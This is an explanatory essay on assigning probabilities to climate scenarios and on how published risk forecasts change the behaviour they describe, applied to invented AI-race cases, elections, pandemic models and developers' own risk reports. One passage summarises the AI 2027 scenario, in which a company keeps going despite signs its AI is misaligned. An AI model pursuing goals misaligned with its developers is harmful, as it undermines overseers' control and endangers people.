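Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, tried to put probabilities on climate policy itself. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, argue that investors can't do without them, because the value of an asset is an average over its possible future earnings. The method has four steps:

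1. Collect economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions and therefore the ideal carbon tax. The researchers started from 5,905 estimates in 207 papers and gave little or no weight to those that implied impossibly large taxes.
2. Shift the estimates down to match what governments actually do. The economists' average was about $157 per tonne of carbon. To estimate the actual figure, the researchers multiplied the price of emission permits by the share of emissions that permit schemes cover. They assumed that this share would rise from about 20% to 30% or 40%, which gave $50 to $70.
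3. Convert each carbon cost into a speed of cutting emissions. In the researchers' economic model, higher costs always went with faster cuts.
4. Simulate the economy and the climate at each speed, and average the results.

As a check, they repeated the calculation without the economists' estimates. They used the distribution that assumes the least beyond an upper limit and the average carbon price from step 2. This maximum-entropy distribution has the form

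$$\varphi(s)=K e^{-\lambda s},$$

where $s$ is the carbon cost and $K$ and $\lambda$ are constants. With an average of $60, it gives only about a 7% chance that governments will act as if carbon cost more than the economists' $157.

Both versions gave similar temperatures. The journal version, *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026), put median warming by 2100 at 2.8°C to 2.9°C, with a 35% to 40% chance of more than 3°C. The 2025 study put the chance of staying below 1.5°C at a few per cent at most.

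The agreement between the two versions is weaker support than it seems, because both use the same average carbon price. That price reflects governments' past reluctance to follow economists' advice, and Rebonato and colleagues assume this reluctance will continue. They derive the probabilities from what economists recommend and what governments have done, without modelling what governments want, so they still treat governments as a chance node.

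Rebonato and colleagues also applied their method to seven scenarios from the forecasting company Oxford Economics. The scenario with almost no emissions cuts received a probability of 57.5%, and the one that continues current policies received only 5%. They explain that the seven scenarios include no intermediate policies, so the probability is concentrated at one end. A different set of scenarios would have spread it out. The 57.5% is therefore a weight used to reproduce their model's averages with seven hand-picked scenarios, not the chance that governments will do almost nothing.

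### The highest-emissions scenario

Climate researchers measure the strength of greenhouse warming as radiative forcing, the extra energy the Earth retains. In the last two rounds of international climate modelling, the warmest standard scenario reached a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. That scenario has no assigned probability.

Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, trace the 8.5 figure to 2007, when researchers chose it to represent the top 10% of scenarios in the literature. Those scenarios weren't designed to be equally likely, so the choice didn't imply a 10% chance of happening. The 8.5 scenarios became very widely used, and critics increasingly questioned whether they were plausible. The IPCC declined to rank its scenarios in 2000, but its most recent assessment describes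 the likelihood of the 8.5 scenarios as low, given changes in the energy sector.

Sarofim and colleagues took 10,000 emissions projections that earlier researchers had built from expert forecasts of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They ran each projection through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, which gave about ten million results.

| Forcing (watts per square metre) | Chance of exceeding it in 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
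|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| 7.0 | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| 4.5 | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| 2.6 | 99% | 95% | 86% |

The chance of a forcing above 8.5 by 2100 is 0.5%, and the chance that people will emit more in 2100 than the current version of the scenario assumes is lower still, at 0.03%. Most of the 0.5% comes from futures in which people emit less but the climate system adds more, for example because land and oceans absorb less carbon than expected. The scenario is therefore a poor description of what people will probably do, but Sarofim and colleagues still recommend it for estimating damage at high temperatures, studying the climate after 2100, and planning against unlikely disasters.

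Their calculation pairs every emissions path with every climate setting, so people emit just as much in the simulations where the planet warms quickly as in those where it warms slowly. Rebonato and colleagues' simulations also combine each speed of cutting emissions with every climate model. Real governments might cut emissions faster if warming turned out worse than expected. If high emissions and a highly sensitive climate each have a probability of 10% and are independent, both happen 1% of the time. If governments that see rapid warming are only half as likely to allow high emissions, both happen 0.5% of the time. Both studies leave out this reaction, so they may overstate the chance of extreme warming, although slow politics and the long life of power stations would limit how much.

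The two studies have similar median warming estimates (Sarofim and colleagues' is 2.8°C), but their agreement is less reassuring because both leave out the same reaction.

Researchers planning the next round of climate modelling chose to lower the top scenario. Sarofim and colleagues write that a workshop report proposed a high scenario "likely below" the old one, possibly near 7 watts per square metre. They estimate that exceeding 7 by 2100 is about 14 times as likely as exceeding 8.5. Lowering the top scenario is a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody assigns a probability to the new one.

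Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, reject both practices as a foundation for climate risk assessment. The sea wall example gives some support to this view, because a planner who discards the worst futures may also discard the reason to build stronger foundations. But a planner who has no idea how unlikely those futures are may spend far too much on them. Even a robust choice depends on the probability. In the example, the city should build the simple low wall if the probability of a large sea-level rise is 0.5%, and the wall that it can raise if the probability is 10%.

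### Who is using the probability

The disagreement between Schneider and the scenario writers looks less fundamental once we consider who will use the probabilities. A city planning a sea wall and an investor valuing a coastal hotel have almost no influence on global emissions. They can treat other people's emissions as a chance node, and they need a forecast that averages over everything governments might do.

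A large country choosing its own climate policy needs estimates of emissions under each option, including the effects of other countries' responses. An average over its possible policies doesn't help it choose, just as it doesn't help a government choose its own AI regulation. O'Neill's method is closer to what the country needs, if it conditions on policies the country could adopt instead of whole storylines.

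When governments negotiate together, global climate policy is almost entirely their choice. If they read that the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C is a few per cent, they might conclude that trying is pointless, although the figure is low mainly because researchers expect governments not to try hard enough. Rebonato and colleagues stress that the target is technologically achievable. They hope their estimates will prove "self-refuting" by persuading governments to cut emissions faster, though they see little sign that this is happening.

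## How published risk estimates change the behaviour they describe

Some climate researchers hoped that governments would read their estimates and respond in ways that made the estimates wrong. An estimate of what AI developers will do can also change what they do, if they read it and believe it. An estimate is reflexive if publishing it changes the behaviour it describes, and self-consistent if it is still correct after everyone has reacted to its publication.

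A change in behaviour is reflexive only if the published forecast causes it. If developers stop racing because a government fines them or an accident frightens them, the change is not reflexive, because they would have stopped even if nobody had published a forecast. The attack rankings that Brown and Cox imagined were reflexive, since the attacker read them before choosing a target.

A Bayesian network can represent the effect of a published estimate on behaviour without a loop, because publication comes before the reaction. The modeller adds a node for the estimate, draws an arrow from it to racing, and calculates the risk that would follow from publishing each possible figure. The modeller then looks for a figure that equals the resulting risk, though there may be several such figures or none.

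### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. Merton imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, causing it to fail. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. In another example, which resembles an arms race, two nations believe that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help bring the war about. Merton also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

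A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to expose because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the teacher may have caused the success or may simply have recognised talent, in which case the pupil would have done well anyway. Researchers can test this by praising randomly chosen pupils to the teacher, but they can rarely run a similar experiment on governments or companies.

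### When a public forecast can still be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a price forecast can change prices and still be right, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument with a drawing. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome that follows from publishing the forecast $p$, with both between 0 and 1. Plot $R$ as a curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, and draw the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, at a forecast for which

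$$R(p^*)=p^*.$$

The proof guarantees that such a forecast exists, but not that a forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. The guarantee also doesn't hold in every setting. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

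### Three ways developers might react

In the invented cases below, the risk of catastrophe depends on the share $q$ of developers who race:

$$\text{risk}=0.02+0.18\,q.$$

The risk is 2% if nobody races and 20% if everybody does. Developers see the published estimate $p$ before they choose.

| Developers' reaction | Self-consistent estimates |
|---|---|
| The share racing falls steadily as the estimate rises: $q=1-4p$ | 11.6% |
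| The share racing jumps from 10% to 90% once the estimate reaches 10% | 3.8% and 18.2% |
| The share racing drops from 90% to 10% once the estimate reaches 10% | None |

Take the steady reaction first. A modeller who sees that all the developers are racing, and ignores their reaction, will publish 20%. Only a fifth of them then race, and the true risk is 5.6%. To find the self-consistent estimate, the modeller solves

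$$p=0.02+0.18(1-4p),\qquad p=\frac{0.20}{1.72}\approx 11.6\%.$$

When the published risk estimate is 11.6%, only 53% of developers race, which produces a risk of 11.6%. The estimate would look much too low the day before publication, when all developers are still racing. It becomes correct because publishing it leads some of them to stop.

The self-consistent estimate also depends on whether developers find it credible. If half of them ignore it and race regardless, $q$ becomes $1-2p$ and the self-consistent estimate rises to 14.7%. A modeller who wrongly expected all of them to respond to it would publish 11.6%, and the true risk would be 15.8%.

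A high estimate might instead lead developers to race, perhaps by convincing them that powerful AI is close and that their rivals are hurrying to build it. If they start racing once the published estimate passes 10%, any lower estimate leads to a risk of 3.8% and any higher one to a risk of 18.2%. A modeller could publish either 3.8% or 18.2% and be right. Later evidence would support whichever figure was published, just as a bank's failure can seem to support the rumour that caused it.

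If a high estimate frightens developers into holding back, the two risks are reversed. Publishing an estimate below 10% leads to a risk of 18.2%, and publishing an estimate of 10% or more leads to a risk of 3.8%. Every published estimate is therefore wrong. The 1954 argument doesn't apply here because it requires the risk to change continuously with the estimate, and this risk jumps at 10%.

This last problem is smaller if the modeller isn't sure where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 8% and 12%, an estimate of 10.2% has about a 55% chance of being high enough to deter racing, and the average risk is also 10.2%. The estimate correctly describes the modeller's uncertainty, although the developers' reaction will produce a risk of either 3.8% or 18.2%.

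Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, offers another solution, which is to choose the forecast at random. Here the modeller could publish 9.9% with probability 43% and 10% otherwise, so that the average estimate and the average risk would both be about 10%. Perdomo proves that forecasters can learn randomised forecasts that are right on average, even if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. But the risk would be 18.2% after the lower estimate and 3.8% after the higher one. Being right on average is also of little use if the modeller publishes only once.

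### Whether developers copy each other

Developers can also learn from a published estimate what their rivals are likely to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. In the earlier games, labs that wanted to match each other were trackers, and labs that each wanted to race alone were hermits.

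In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations when a forecast turns out to be wrong. If the group includes enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, without knowing how many people will believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, credibility matters most, because a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. Among trackers, the announcement "most labs will hold back" might therefore be right if it came from a trusted institution but wrong if it came from a little-known one with the same evidence. However, the model assumes a very large number of small actors, whereas a leading AI company knows that its own choice will affect its rivals.

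### Revising the estimate after each reaction

A modeller who doesn't know how developers will react could publish an estimate, see how many race, and then publish a revised estimate. With the steady reaction, a modeller who starts at 20% will next publish 5.6%, then 16.0%, 8.5% and 13.9%, gradually approaching 11.6%. Each extra point in the estimate lowers the true risk by 0.72 points, so each error is smaller than the last.

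A stronger reaction prevents this. If the share racing were $1-8p$, or zero if that is negative, the self-consistent estimate would be 8.2%. But a modeller who started at 20% would find a risk of 2%. Publishing 2% would raise the risk to 17.1%, and publishing 17.1% would lower it to 2% again, so the estimates would alternate between these two values and never reach 8.2%.

Computer scientists call this process performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example is a bank that predicts a high chance of default, charges the customer a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the resulting data converges if the measure of error meets certain conditions and people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*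 (2026) surveys later work on finding algorithms that do well on the data their own predictions produce.

Most of this research concerns many small predictions about individuals, such as loan applicants. An AI risk estimate is a single public figure about a whole industry, which makes it more like the economists' forecasts. Modellers also cannot retrain a model on repeated catastrophes, but they can at least observe how many developers are racing and how much those developers spend on safety, and revise those parts of the estimate.

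### Accuracy can reward exaggeration

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable predictions from optimal ones. A prediction is stable if no other prediction would better fit the data that results when people react to it. It is optimal if it has the smallest error when each possible prediction is judged after people have reacted to it. A self-consistent estimate is stable but may not be optimal.

Suppose we score a forecaster by the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. With the steady reaction, the self-consistent estimate of 11.6% has an average squared error of 0.103. An estimate of 23% has an average squared error of 0.071, even though the true risk is then 3.4%. The exaggerated estimate scores better because it makes catastrophe rarer, and rarer events are easier to forecast.

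Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. It happens to make the world safer here, but a forecaster's score improves whenever the outcome becomes more certain, even if it becomes less safe. A forecaster who correctly stated a 99% risk of catastrophe would have an average error of about 0.010, which is a better score than the 0.037 of one who correctly stated a 3.8% risk.

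Requiring forecasts to be self-consistent doesn't solve the problem either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which methods for finding stable predictions converge on the prediction with the largest error. Perdomo likewise shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them. A forecaster therefore needs a goal besides a good score and has to state it.

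### Election forecasts and turnout

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly people react to the published estimate. If the share of developers racing were $1-0.2p$, publishing 20% would lower the true risk only to 19.3%, and the modeller could ignore the effect. Elections provide some of the best evidence on how strongly people react to forecasts, because researchers can decide who sees one.

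*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. It also reports survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, in which Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and people who were this confident were less likely to report voting. The survey result is weaker evidence, since people who cared less about the election may have been both more complacent and less likely to vote.

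By contrast, in two large field experiments in the United States, one of them with more than 16,000 voters in 2010, researchers changed people's beliefs about how close an election was and found no evidence that expecting a close race raised turnout. The two sets of results can both be right, because a statement that a candidate has an 85% chance of winning may affect people differently from a poll showing a narrow lead. But together they don't support a general rule that forecasts keep voters at home.

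Forecasts may also change which party people vote for. Simon was interested in bandwagon effects, which help the leading party, and underdog effects, which help the one behind. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect but no underdog effect. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness, and reports that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. In a 1971 experiment, poll results changed votes only when combined with emotional appeals. If that holds more widely, a vivid story about an AI race may affect readers more than the probability attached to it.

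Voters are only loosely comparable to AI developers. A single vote rarely decides an election, so a small change in motivation can keep someone from voting. A company deciding whether to race has far more at stake than a voter, and often has better information than the forecaster.

### Pandemic models

How governments reacted to pandemic models is a closer comparison. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which compared the likely demand for intensive care beds in Britain with the number available. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White et al., 2021) argues that the report may have changed the course of the pandemic by influencing scientific advisers, the government and the public.

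The evidence is strongest for the government. Britain drastically changed its strategy immediately after the Imperial report came out, and within days it had adopted almost all of the recommended measures. Earlier in March, the government's scientific advisers had offered ministers a range of options. They discussed the report on March 16, and two days later they made a single firm recommendation, to close schools. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that the report's graph of intensive care beds may have been the first time some of them saw how large the shortage would be. The timing fits this explanation, but the outbreak was also getting worse that week.

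Van Basshuysen and colleagues call the direct effect on individuals more speculative. Many people reduced their contacts before any rules required it. They may have been reacting to published forecasts, or equally to the number of people already ill, in which case the effect wasn't reflexive. It is often impossible to tell which, because people may not know whether the news they read came from a model.

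One of the three inputs that most influenced Imperial's results was how much social distancing would reduce people's contacts. That depends on how seriously people take the threat, and so perhaps on the model's own results. An AI risk model has the same problem if it includes a number for how carefully developers will follow a safety rule.

A successful warning can damage the reputation of the people who gave it. Critics compared the deaths Imperial projected under weak measures with the deaths that followed much stronger ones, and called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think this scepticism may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to order the short lockdown its advisers urged in autumn 2020. If AI companies slowed down after a warning and no catastrophe followed, the forecasters could expect similar criticism.

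### AI forecasts and their readers

It is easier to document that powerful people have read warnings about AI than that the warnings changed what they did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a race in which competition with China pushes a leading American company to continue despite signs that its AI is misaligned. In an alternative ending, the company slows down. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He could have worried about China without reading the scenario, so his answer isn't evidence that it made him more cautious or more inclined to race.

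Some researchers worry that describing AI development as a race encourages one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that it could lead developers to cut corners on safety. The mechanism is plausible, and resembles Merton's example of the two nations. Biggs gives another example, in which police expect a crowd to be violent, attack it, and so provoke violence. To judge whether this happened, we only need to know whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had held back, not whether it was inherently peaceful. For AI, the equivalent question is whether companies would have spent less or moved more slowly if people had talked about competition differently. Rivals' products and huge potential profits would have pushed them to hurry anyway.

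Biggs also excludes cases where the participants understand what is going on. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, and they know this is why. The AI race may be similar, at least for company leaders who say they would pause if everyone else did. Correcting a false belief can stop a bank run, but it wouldn't stop a race that each company joins because it correctly expects the others to continue.

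The calls to slow down in 2026 could be a reaction in the other direction. In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatories by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei also called for pacing in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported his call.

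All of this followed years of published warnings, but that doesn't show that the warnings caused it. Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may have become worried without reading a forecast. Companies may also have commercial motives, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. A developer can also sign a letter calling for a slowdown while continuing to race, and in the invented cases the risk falls only if $q$ falls.

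Game models differ on whether a frightening estimate would make developers more or less likely to race. Greater danger can rule out racing in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model but can encourage it in Tan's. To predict the effect of a warning, a modeller therefore first has to decide which game the developers think they are playing.

### Developers' estimates of their own risk

AI developers also publish assessments of the risk from their own models. Unlike an outside forecaster, a developer partly controls whether its estimate comes true. Suppose a company reports that a model carries a 1% risk if only its employees can use it, and managers then treat the low figure as permission to release the model to everyone. If the risk after release is 4%, the report was accurate when the company wrote it, but the release made it misleading.

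A single figure for both cases would also require the company to forecast its own decision. That forecast doesn't help the managers decide, just as a government's forecast of its own regulation doesn't help it choose that regulation. The managers need to compare the 1% and the 4%. Regulators and rivals may want the company's forecast as well, but they have reason to be careful with it, because the company gains from their reaction. A low figure may prevent regulation, while a high one may support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

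Risk reports can still be useful commitments. If a company says that its estimate assumes certain safeguards, outsiders can check whether it keeps them. Publishing the estimate could then make the company more careful, which would be a desirable reflexive effect. To test this, researchers could check whether companies keep the safeguards they mention in their reports more often than similar ones they don't mention. They would have to allow for the possibility that companies mention only the safeguards they already planned to keep.

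### Conditional estimates, stated reactions and withholding

The simplest remedy is to publish what the risk would be under each kind of behaviour. In the invented cases, a modeller could report a risk of 2% if no developers race, 11% if half do and 20% if all do. These figures stay correct whatever the developers decide after reading them. Van Basshuysen and colleagues make the same point about Imperial's report, which gave separate projections for different policies. The report helped determine which projection came closest to reality, but that didn't make the others wrong.

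Readers given several conditional estimates may remember only the most alarming one, as Imperial's critics did. The estimates can also be wrong if their conditions leave out behaviour that matters. Report 9 allowed for different policies but not for people who cut their contacts without being told to. Similarly, an AI estimate for "half of the developers race" could be wrong if those who race become more careful after reading it.

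To give readers a single forecast, the modeller must also predict how people will react to it. The modeller can then publish the figure with and without that reaction: "20% if developers carry on as now, or 11.6% if each extra point in this estimate persuades 4% of them to hold back." Others can then dispute the 4% separately from the rest of the model. Van Basshuysen and colleagues favour building reactions into models in this way and want social scientists to help, but they acknowledge that these reactions are poorly understood and change over time.

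Withholding the estimate avoids the reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones, which can affect events. With the steady reaction, a private estimate of 20% would be correct, but only because all the developers kept racing. Publishing the self-consistent estimate would cut the risk to 11.6%. Withholding makes more sense if a high figure would start a race, or if an attacker could use the details. Even then, the estimate may leak, and developers may draw their own conclusions from the lack of a published figure.

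### Whether the forecaster becomes an advocate

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. This distinction helps answer the objection that a forecaster who takes reactions into account is trying to change the world rather than describe it. The paper also notes that some predictions are meant to have an effect, such as a warning of illness that helps to prevent it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues similarly compare pandemic modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that smoking and drinking will probably kill him. If the patient changes his habits and lives, people don't think less of the doctor for making that prediction.

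They still oppose designing a model to produce a desired reaction, and call for "no wishful modelling". In their view, people may judge a model's effects afterwards, but those effects shouldn't influence how modellers build, select or use it. LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021) defends the same rule on the grounds that people disagree about which outcomes are desirable.

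The rule works well when there is one self-consistent estimate. With the steady reaction, a modeller who publishes 11.6% has predicted the developers' behaviour rather than chosen it. One who publishes 23% to frighten them has exaggerated, even though the risk then falls to 3.4%. The exaggeration would probably not work for long, because developers who discovered it would stop believing the estimates. If they all went back to racing, the risk would return to 20%, and the next honest warning would have no effect.

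The rule gives less guidance when 3.8% and 18.2% are both self-consistent, because either would be accurate if published. A modeller who ignores the reaction still affects the outcome, since publishing 9% leads to the safer outcome and publishing 11% to the more dangerous one. The modeller could honestly publish both figures and explain that the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other. But developers who race after reading "18.2%" might react differently to "3.8% or 18.2%", so the modeller would need to study their reaction again. If the modeller has to publish one number, 3.8% is a reasonable choice because it is just as accurate as 18.2% and far fewer people are likely to die. That is a value judgement, and the modeller should state it next to the number.
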